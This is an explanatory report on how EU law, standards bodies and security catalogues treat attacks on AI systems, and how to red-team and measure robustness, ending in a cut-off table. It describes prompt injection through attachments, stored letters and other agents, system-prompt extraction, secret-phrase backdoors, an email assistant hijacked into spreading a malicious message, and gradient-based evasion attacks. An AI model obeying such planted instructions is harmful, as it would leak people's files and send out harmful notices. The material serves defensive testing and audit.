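Nolte and colleagues find four general difficulties, starting with vocabulary. Robustness in machine learning includes resistance to an attacker, but the AI Act uses the term for problems with unintentional causes and places attacks under cybersecurity. The expert group's 2019 guidelines had included resilience to attack in technical robustness, and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the law. A provider could therefore give an auditor an honest "robustness report" that covers fog, worn-out sensors and blurred images but no attacks.

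The Act also fits awkwardly with the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents. A certificate under that law can still count as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that it covers them. The 2026 amendments add a similar rule for systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. These rules spare companies duplicate paperwork, but anyone relying on such a certificate as evidence of resistance to adversarial inputs would still need to check which attacks the assessors considered.

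The second difficulty is that the law regulates systems while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component of a system separately and then combine the results, but they acknowledge that the components' defences may depend on one another.

That dependence can change the result a great deal. Suppose the agency puts a filter in front of its model. Tested separately against the year's 200 hostile messages, the filter lets 20 through and the model obeys 20. If the two fail independently, we would expect two attacks to succeed, which is one tenth of one tenth of the 200. But if the same 20 messages beat both the filter and the model, all 20 will succeed, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for those messages. A system that fails twice a year and one that fails 20 times can have the same component figures, so somebody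 has to test the assembled system.

The third difficulty is that the Act leaves the choice of accuracy measure to the provider. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its accuracy on altered ones, where a smaller gap means a more robust model. A model may therefore look more robust under one accuracy measure than under another.

Different measures of the same attack can give very different results. If 10 out of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and a filter catches eight of them with no false alarms, it classifies 998 payments correctly, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. If the fraudsters then learn to disguise their payments and the filter catches none, it still classifies 990 correctly, or 99 per cent. The attack lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the share of fraud caught falls from 80 per cent to zero. Nolte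 and colleagues suggest that researchers study "robustness hacking", the selection of measures that make a system look more robust. Others have already documented the same practice for fairness.

Finally, the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent". A lifecycle might begin with the first design or only when the system goes into service. Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean low variance, so that a robustness score stays close to its average over time, but nobody has fixed how low the variance must be, and it will depend on the context. Low variance in attack results could also mislead unless testers keep the attacks up to date. A provider that repeats the same 100 attacks every quarter may report the same excellent score for three years while attackers move on to other methods.

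### How resilient is "appropriate"?

The four difficulties matter more because the law sets no specific level. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and cybersecurity measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Other parts of the Act narrow this a little. Providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. Because the state of the art changes, providers must regularly reassess what is appropriate.

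Nolte and colleagues point out that the wording seems to set a slightly lower standard for attacks than for accidents, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is justified because a provider largely controls the faults in its own system but not what outsiders attempt. Like the NCSC, they do not expect a complex model to withstand every attack.

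Judging providers against the state of the art is realistic, but it makes an auditor's job difficult. If attacks on a type of system succeed half the time even against the best known defences, a provider with the same failure rate has matched the state of the art. The risk to the people affected may still be unacceptable, in which case the system should not be on the market. The Act supports that conclusion because it also requires the residual risk to be acceptable, but it lets the provider make the first judgement about its own product.

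Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues want these benchmarks and methods, along with standards and the Commission's guidelines, to define the required levels, but they propose no threshold themselves. A single threshold for all high-risk systems would make little sense, since a toy and a medical device do not face the same attackers or cause the same harm. Standards for particular uses could be more exact.

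### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, which may be internal or external, and must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". An explanatory recital mentions attempts to bypass safety measures, model theft, unauthorised releases and accidental leaks. The 2026 postponement did not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

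On paper, this is a firmer testing duty than anything in Australia, where red teaming is given as an example to developers and recommended to agencies. Yet "adequate" is no more exact than "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" sets a lower standard, requiring a bare minimum rather than the right level for the situation. The German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both terms, which suggests that the legislators intended no difference.

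Article 55 does not require robustness against accidents. It also applies to the model rather than the products that others build with it, so the provider's tests need not cover anything like the agency's assistant. When a general-purpose model is part of a high-risk system, both sets of rules apply.

Amendments to Article 25 of the Act should make it easier to pass test results along this chain. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide. If a second company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

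### A ban that depends on safeguards

The 2026 amendments also make a product's legality depend partly on how well it resists misuse. From 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless that system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

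According to a recital, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse, including ways around the safeguards, and correct misuse that they observe or that others report. For the image generators the law covers, this amounts to a duty to resist jailbreaks. The word "demonstrably" implies that a provider needs test results, and the law allows red teaming to check compliance even where producing the material would otherwise be a crime. How much reduction is "sufficient" remains open here too.

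This rule protects the person in the picture, who may never have used the system. It is close to the original Australian idea that resistance to attack is a matter of privacy, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

### The draft European standard

European product law usually states a general requirement and leaves the details to technical standards. If the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirement. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025.

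The standard on attacks, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. It does not yet have harmonised status, so following it creates no legal presumption of conformity. If the schedule holds, providers would have almost eleven months between publication and the first application date, although the Commission would still have to accept the standard.

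Under the draft, a provider first describes the circumstances in which the system operates and the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and the risks they create. For each type of attack, it selects measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Finally, it tests the system and documents the results.

The tests include resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, attempts to exploit the model or algorithm, and red teaming that combines several attacks. A separate clause covers what testers assume about the attacker's knowledge.

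The CEN-CENELEC draft also fills several of the gaps that Nolte and colleagues found. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits. It includes organisational measures, which Article 15 mentions for accidents but not for attacks. It also defines direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instruction in, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants it in material that the system will read later. But the section on threats against generative AI is only about a page long, after some eleven pages on the attacks and flaws that the Act lists.

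In the introduction, CEN-CENELEC allow a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its documentation. This flexibility is useful in a field that changes quickly, but an auditor will have to judge whether "not reasonably attainable" means impossible or just expensive. CEN-CENELEC also caution that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

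The draft standard's stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough, and it includes a clause on acceptance criteria. The freely published contents list, introduction and definitions give no numerical pass level. Organisations whose systems are not high-risk can also use the standard, so the agency could voluntarily adopt the standard's sequence of tests.

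### ETSI, the NCSC and NIST

ETSI, another European standards organisation, has already finished its requirements. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025) grew out of the UK government's code of practice, and ETSI has since turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Developers "shall" test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, and the organisations that operate the systems "shall" test them before deployment. Both "should" use independent testers with relevant skills and address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in their threat modelling.

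The ETSI standard uses "shall" for security testing by both the provider and the deployer, while the Australian technical standard uses weaker wording. However, the ETSI standard requires only that a test be done, without specifying a result, and organisations choose whether to adopt it. Following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

The NCSC is less prescriptive. In its principles for machine learning, it asks designers to model the threats to their system, analyse the vulnerabilities inherent in the technology, and then choose measures that suit their own case. The result depends heavily on who does the analysis, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same system. Since the NCSC denies that anyone can assure complete security, it has good reason to avoid a checklist that might look like a guarantee.

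In the United States, NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), which covers systems that produce text, images or other content, suggests red teaming, among other actions, to assess resilience to prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. This is a wider range of attacks than the Australian standard or Article 15 names. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. A company can use these profiles to show that it considered the right subjects, but they include no score that would show its system is resistant.

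### The requirements compared

| Text | Whom it binds | Attacks it names | Evidence it calls for | Numerical pass level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence Centre guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Jailbreaks and prompt manipulation | Acceptance criteria, test results, written authorisation | None |
| Digital Transformation Agency technical standard, criteria 104 and 107 | Australian Government agencies, with encouragement to apply it | Poisoning, backdoors, evasion, reverse engineering | Tests for well-known vulnerabilities ("must"); adversarial testing ("should") | None |
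| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples or evasion, confidentiality attacks | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | None ("appropriate") |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Circumvention of safety measures, model theft, other cyberattacks (in a recital) | Documented adversarial testing | None ("adequate") |
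| AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Providers of systems that can foreseeably produce the banned images, from 2 December 2026 | Foreseeable ways round the safeguards | Safeguards that demonstrably work | None ("sufficiently reduce") |
| CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 | Nobody yet | The attacks in Article 15, plus prompt injection | Several kinds of security test, acceptance criteria, documentation | None in the freely published part |
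| ETSI baseline requirements | Organisations that adopt them | Data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference | Security tests by developer and operator | None |
| NCSC principles | Nobody (voluntary) | Attacks on machine learning in general | Threat model and vulnerability analysis | None |
| NIST *Generative AI Profile* | Nobody (voluntary) | Prompt injection, adversarial examples, poisoning, membership inference, model extraction | Red teaming, as a suggested action | None |

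## Finding the system's vulnerabilities

Most of the standards and laws above call for searching an AI system for weaknesses, but few explain how. A sensible search begins with planning, in which the testers define the system's boundary, list what is worth protecting, trace every route by which untrusted content can enter, and write the threat model. They then choose attacks from published catalogues, try them, rank the findings, and test again after each fix. The planning deserves as much care as the attacks, because testers won't attack a route that is missing from the plan.

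### From the boundary to the threat model

The boundary determines which parts the testers will attack. For the agency's assistant, it should include the whole system, even easily forgotten parts such as the program that turns attachments into text. According to Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI*, joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US covers risks from components, integrations and downstream use, as well as from the agents' own behaviour. Testing only the model would miss many of these risks.

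To list what is worth protecting, the NCSC suggests asking what the whole system would look like if its machine learning component failed, and what virtual, physical and reputational harm would follow. It recommends working out worst cases for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the agency, these might be a leaked case file, a false notice telling someone that her payments have stopped, and an inbox that is down for a week. Because the assistant could send such a notice, its authority to write in the agency's name is also an asset, although it would not appear in an inventory of databases.

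The agency's written instructions to the model are harder to protect. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of such instructions in some tests of certain language models. The agency should assume that outsiders can read its instructions, and keep passwords and names out of them.

Tracing the routes for untrusted content usually takes longer than expected. Such content can arrive in the body of a message, in attachment text that no human reader would see, or in the case files, which contain letters from the public. A letter sent in March can have no effect until June, when the assistant opens the file to answer a different question. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single malicious document in a system's reference database served several of an attacker's goals. They also describe planted instructions that make an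 email assistant send copies of the malicious message to everyone in its user's address book. Text written by an outsider therefore remains untrusted wherever the agency stores it, and messages from a friendly organisation's assistant are untrusted too.

The threat model then pairs these routes with people who might use them. It must also state what each attacker knows. The NCSC warns that public information can help attackers more than its publisher expects. If the agency announces which openly available model its assistant uses, an outsider can develop attacks on a copy and then try them on the real system. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks developed on downloadable models also work on models that outsiders can only query. Even if the agency limits outsiders to a few messages a day, they can practise on the copy for as long as they like.

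For the assistant, the result might look like this:

| Entry point | Attacker | Goal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an incoming message | A stranger posing as an enquirer | Receive somebody else's file | Loss of privacy, possible fraud |
| Attachment | A client's violent former husband | Learn her new address | Danger to her life |
| Letter already stored in a case file | The other party to a dispute | Distort later replies about the case | A missed deadline or lost payment |
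| Message from another organisation's assistant | Someone who has taken control of that assistant | Make the agency pass the attack on | Further victims, who trusted the agency's name |
| Many messages at once | Someone with a grudge | Start long, useless tasks | Delays for genuine enquirers and a large bill |
| Update to the model or a component | An intruder at a supplier | Plant behaviour that a secret phrase sets off | Leaks that are hard to trace |

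A victim's former husband and a stranger might use the same technique, but the former husband knows her name, her date of birth and perhaps her case number. A test in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim would understate the danger from the former husband.

### What the catalogues contribute

A table like this identifies who might attack and where, but not how. Testers can find known methods of attack in catalogues, the most widely used of which come from NIST, MITRE and OWASP.

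Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST is the best guide to the kinds of attack that exist. It describes the attacker, classifies each attack by the type of AI system and the stage of the system's life cycle, and numbers each type of attack. Its index for generative AI lists indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under availability, integrity and privacy. A tester who has only tried to extract case files can see from this that harms to availability and integrity remain untested. Auditors can also use the numbers to check whether two reports describe the same attack. NIST has since flagged an error on the page where the index begins, so users should look for the correction. The taxonomy offers no advice on how much risk to accept, and it covers agents only briefly because security research on them was still early in March 2025.

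MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. According to the NCSC, ATLAS draws on observed attacks, demonstrations by red teams, and academic research. An entry therefore does not prove that criminals use the technique, but a recent filter lets users separate emerging techniques from mature ones. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies, and a change to monthly releases. The same project has produced scripts for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plans to publish them.

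ATLAS is particularly useful for working out the order of events in an attack. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers depended on. The agency's testers could do the same. A planted instruction may arrive in a message, an attachment or an old letter, in any wording or language, but to steal a file the attacker must get the assistant to open a record that doesn't belong to the enquirer and send the contents out. Testing those two actions thoroughly may reveal more than testing another hundred wordings.

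In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit community of software security specialists, released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. The list draws on contributions from hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which broadly means that a system has more power to act than its job requires. The list continues with supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in how systems store and retrieve reference material, and careless handling of outputs.

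OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for its separate list on agents. The list begins with "agent goal hijack", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as malicious content redirecting the agent. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows that the list also includes poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. In the table above, the old letter is an example of poisoned memory, and the message from another organisation's assistant is an example of insecure communication.

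OWASP's rankings reflect a whole industry, so the agency should not adopt them as its own. They also rest partly on incidents that victims noticed and disclosed, which favours obvious attacks such as flooding an inbox over the theft of a single file, which may never be discovered. The lists are more useful as a starting point for testing. OWASP links the 2026 edition to NIST, to ATLAS and to CWE, a general catalogue of software weaknesses. A tester can start with "excessive agency", see in ATLAS how attackers have exploited it, and record the result under a NIST number.

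### Experts, the public and programs

Testers have to define success before anyone sends an attack. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, part of the Australian Government's AI technical standard, requires agencies to set pass and fail criteria and to keep testers and developers somewhat independent of each other. It also warns that a single test run may not be enough, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a hostile message works once in every 50 attempts. A tester who sends it once will miss the weakness 98 per cent of the time. With 50 attempts she will still miss it about 36 per cent of the time, and with 150 about 5 per cent.

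In expert red teaming, a small group of skilled people study the system and attack it. They are good at combining weaknesses. An expert might notice that the assistant accepts a case number as proof of identity and that the number is visible through the window of the agency's envelopes, so anyone who sees an envelope could open the file without any clever wording. An automated tool would not find this without information about the envelopes. But expert time is expensive, and a team of three with two weeks will mostly try what has worked before. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

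A bug bounty invites the public to search for vulnerabilities and pays rewards only for valid reports. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report failures in AI systems, outsiders bring independence, new approaches and a wider range of subject knowledge. A fluent speaker of a minority language or a former benefits officer may think of something that the experts would not. However, the sponsor also pays staff to read every report, including the worthless ones. The bounty's rules also affect what people look for. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and directs reports of prohibited content elsewhere. The agency could not let strangers attack real case files, so it would need a public copy of the system with fictitious files, and the copy might not contain the weaknesses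 in the real system's permissions. A lack of reports would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that nobody tried to find any vulnerabilities.

Automated red teaming uses programs to send attacks in large numbers. Vassilev and colleagues mention two open-source tools for this, Garak and PyRIT. Some programs replay a fixed collection of known attacks. Others use language models to search for failures in other language models. One model writes an attack, the target responds, and another model, acting as judge, scores the response. The attacking model uses the score to revise its attack and tries again, sometimes over a long conversation. This process requires only the ability to query each model, and no person has to refine the attacks. Developers can also use the judge's scores to train a better attacker.

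Each attempt takes few resources, so a program can cover thousands of wordings and repeat each one. The Digital Transformation Agency considers manual testing unable to cover an AI system sufficiently over its life. But the results of an automated search depend on how accurately the judge identifies successful attacks. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed, and the judge recognises 18 of the successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. The testers would receive about 218 alarms, of which only one in 12 would be real. They would have to review every alarm and would still miss two successful attacks.

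An attacker, a target and a judge from the same family of models may also share blind spots. Vassilev and colleagues similarly warn that detectors based on language models can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. Where possible, the agency should use a test that needs no judgement. It could add a fictitious client with an unusual name to the copied case files and have an ordinary program check outgoing mail for that name. The check would be fast and exact, but it would miss a reply that revealed the client's address without her name.

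Another useful method is "metamorphic" testing, which the Digital Transformation Agency suggests for systems that have no single correct output. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. This method can easily be adapted to attacks. For example, if a tester adds a hidden instruction to an enquiry about office hours, the reply should stay much the same. If the reply becomes vaguer, or the assistant opens a file it did not need, the hidden instruction has had some influence even though the attack failed. An expert can then follow up on this partial success.

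This suggests that the agency should budget for the automated search first, because experts are too expensive to use for finding what a program could find overnight. The experts can then concentrate on the search's near misses and on combinations of weaknesses. Public testing makes more sense once the obvious faults are fixed, since otherwise the agency will pay many people to report the same ones.

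### Ranking the findings and testing again

Ranking attacks by their chance of success multiplied by the number of attempts can be misleading. Suppose one attack makes the assistant waste a few minutes and works one time in five, while another reveals a case file and works one time in a hundred. Over the year's 200 hostile messages, the agency could expect 40 short delays if every message used the first attack, or two leaked files if every message used the second. The agency should still rank the leak first, because it can recover a few minutes of computing time but cannot take back an address once a violent man has it. A sensible ranking considers first the worst harm to any person and whether anyone could reverse it, then how easily and how often the attack works.

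The person who fixes a weakness should also record its cause. If the assistant leaked a file because its account could open every file, blocking one hostile phrase would leave the cause in place. The retest should include the original attack, new variants of it, and a sample of ordinary enquiries to check that the assistant still does its job.

The agency should also keep the attacks that failed. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures weaknesses at a particular moment, and that the result may change if researchers invent new attacks or the developer trains the model further or makes it more capable. A more capable model may follow a complicated planted instruction that its predecessor could not understand. If the provider updates the model, the agency can quickly rerun its old attacks.

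### When the search finds nothing

Suppose testers send 300 hostile messages and all of them fail. If a share *p* of such messages works, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is one in a hundred and *n* is 300. A success rate above one in a hundred is therefore unlikely, but a rate just below that is still quite possible and could mean nearly two leaked files a year. The testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to make a rate above one in a thousand equally unlikely.

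Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the 300 messages are a random sample of those the agency will receive, and attackers do not choose their messages at random. If one wording in a million opens the files, the testers will probably never send it, but an attacker who finds it may share it with others.

More testing helps only up to a point. Six entry points, 20 techniques, five goals and eight languages make 4,800 combinations, and 50 attempts at each would take 240,000 runs. The Digital Transformation Agency accepts that full coverage may not be viable and suggests testing a sample of the combinations. Sampling works well for faults that affect many inputs, but it is likely to miss a fault that one secret phrase triggers. Vassilev and colleagues report that such hidden behaviour can survive further training, and they cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues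 on a kind that nobody could detect. It is still uncertain whether anyone can plant this undetectable kind in a practical system. If someone can, the agency would have to rely on checking where its model came from, because testing would not find the problem.

A search that finds no weaknesses is stronger evidence of security if the agency can show that its testers would have found some. One way to check is to plant ten known weaknesses in the copied system without telling the testers. If they find nine of these and nothing else, that is some evidence that the system has few other weaknesses. Finding only four would mostly show that the testers miss a lot. Even nine out of ten does not guarantee that the system is secure, because the agency can only plant the kinds of weakness that its staff can imagine.

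### Reports from outsiders

Users and independent researchers find some weaknesses that developers and deployers miss. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers and deployers of general-purpose AI cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in ways its developers did not expect. Whoever finds a problem then has to work out whether it counts as a flaw and whom to tell.

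Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker, and it may not have harmed anyone yet. An "incident" is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. They define both "hazard", the safety engineers' term, and "vulnerability", the security professionals' term, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The broad term "flaw" avoids some fruitless arguments about what counts as a vulnerability. Tuovinen and Halunen doubted that a chatbot's failure to follow restrictions on its choice of words was one, but it could still be a flaw, and its finder could report it without first proving that an attacker might benefit.

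Most reporting channels accept less than this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them, run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Some accepted only reports of vulnerabilities and others only reports of incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the researchers they consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied to a particular flaw. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead, which informs attackers and developers at the same time.

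Separate reporting channels are especially unhelpful when one attack works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same weakness. A researcher may therefore have to complete five different forms to warn five companies, and any company she doesn't warn remains exposed.

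FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Its creators developed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It builds on a 2025 paper led by Longpre, which described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable. The form accepts every kind of flaw and first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all, depending on the answers. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. The system keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone seeking unfixed flaws.

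The form's design is sensible, but its effect is unproven. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also doesn't reduce the number of reports a developer has to read, and easier reporting could well increase it.

A researcher who tests a system without permission may break its terms of use, and perhaps a law against unauthorised access. A "safe harbour" is a commitment, from a company or in law, not to punish people who test in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential and acknowledge that a reporting form cannot resolve questions of liability. The legal risk is greatest with child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore directs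 such reports to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

A deployer should also accept reports of flaws, because the developers' channels in the survey accept reports only about the developers' own systems. If a citizen writes to the agency's assistant and receives a stranger's file, the fault may lie in the agency's permissions, and the model's supplier may be unable to fix it. The agency should publish an address for such reports and state what testers may do. For example, it might require them to stop at the first real record, delete it, and give the agency a fixed time to fix the flaw before they publish. The agency should also log which version of the model produced each reply. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how it was accessed, and a member of the public will rarely know any of these.

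### What organisations do in practice

Many organisations have lacked the knowledge to find their systems' vulnerabilities. In 2022, the NCSC cited studies showing that many machine learning practitioners did not know about the specific weaknesses of their algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them. It noted that data science courses do not always cover security, and that people who are expert in building models may not know how to protect them.

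For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers who build AI systems at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Participants in 17 of the interviews discussed "privacy protection and security", almost always as a question of handling data. They talked about removing names, restricting access, consulting ethics committees and keeping the trust of the organisations that supplied data. Several mentioned technical methods, such as federated learning, which trains a model on separate collections of data without bringing them together. One had deliberately chosen data that raised no privacy concerns.

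These results do not include attacks on the models. In their discussion, however, Sanderson and colleagues advised developers to consider robustness to deliberately corrupted inputs, partly because such inputs might make a system leak sensitive data.

The study's method may explain the participants' apparent lack of attention to attackers. Before each interview, the participant received a summary of the eight principles. Like the government's own short version, it mentioned privacy and data but not attacks, so participants naturally talked about data. The interviews were also short, with a median length of 37 minutes, and all took place in one research organisation before chatbots were in wide use. They are therefore weak evidence of what Australian developers knew, even then. There is stronger support in them for a narrower conclusion, that an organisation should not expect its staff to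 carry out duties that are missing from the short version of a principle if that is the only version it circulates.

There have been some signs of change since then. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with ATLAS, including National Australia Bank, several other banks and a hospital company, so some large users of AI now study attacks as well as buying defences. Firms that volunteer for a security project are not typical, though. Even the specialists Longpre and colleagues consulted in 2025 often did not know where to report a flaw, and AI researchers knew less than software security experts about the public bodies that coordinate repairs.

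Sanderson and colleagues suggest treating privacy and security as two separate principles in guidance for developers. They say security typically means good practice in software engineering and deployment, while privacy requires methods specific to AI, such as differential privacy. Separating them would make it easier to assign each to someone qualified. But prompt injection fits neither description well, so each team could leave the testing to the other, as with the split between Principles 4 and 5.

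## Measuring resistance in image recognition and other classifiers

Finding a vulnerability proves that an attack can work, but whoever approves a system also needs to know how often it works. This has been measured most exactly for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The driverless car's sign model is a classifier, and so are spam filters and programs that screen uploaded photographs for nudity.

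### The attacker's problem

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe evasion as a problem of optimisation. The attacker starts with an ordinary input *x*, whose correct class is *y*, and looks for an altered version *x′* that the model *f* will get wrong. The attacker must keep the distance *D* between the two within a limit ε. The loss *L* is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, so the attacker's task is to

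maximise *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) over every *x′* for which *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

Testers can average this worst-case loss over many inputs. They can also find the smallest change to each input that causes an error, then average the sizes of those changes.

A small limit on how much an attacker can change an image is meant to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a tree, and the model would be right to answer "tree". A colour picture consists of pixels, each with three brightness values (red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. The most common limit for images, called an ℓ∞ limit, applies to each value separately. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight steps, which people can hardly see. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared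 changes, so the attacker can alter a few values a lot or many values slightly.

A simple calculation shows why such small changes can be enough. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total score is above zero. The attacker subtracts 8/255 from every value with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00003, but together they can lower it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If the model converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, a score of 2 means it is 88 per cent confident that it sees a stop sign. The attack can reduce that score to −2.7 and the confidence to 6 per cent.

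Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out. A camera can therefore work well on a grainy picture and still fail against an attacker. Neural networks, which most image recognition systems use, are not linear like this model, but they often behave similarly when the changes are this small.

### How testers look for the worst case

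Testers usually cannot calculate the worst permitted change to a picture, so they search for a harmful one. Most searches use the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss, a measure of the model's error, would rise or fall if each input value changed slightly. An attack program uses gradients to adjust the picture and increase the loss, much as developers use them in training to adjust the model's weights and reduce it. The program moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD).

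Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. A better attack might fool the model on more pictures, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this on 50 photographs, of which one robust model classified 46 correctly before any attack. A basic PGD attack left 29 correct, or 58 per cent. An improved gradient attack left 27, and a second one with a different measure of error fooled the model on one more, which lowered its robust accuracy to 52 per cent. The same model scores 59.53 per cent in the full evaluation, so 50 pictures are too few for a precise result.

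AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, makes the result depend less on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth only sends queries and observes the answers. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that basic PGD is often unreliable because it uses a fixed step size and a single measure of error, whereas AutoAttack needs no fixed step size. According to *RobustBench*, a large study with AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than almost all the original evaluations of published defences.

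*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that attacks are significantly stronger when the computer stores numbers with 32 bits instead of 16. Two laboratories could therefore run the same standard attack on the same model and publish different scores, so an auditor should ask for the settings as well as the result.

### The current scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy, mostly under AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares RobustBench's highest-ranked model for each test with an ordinary model that was not trained to resist attacks.

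| Pictures | Limit on the change | Top model, no attack | Top model, under attack | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
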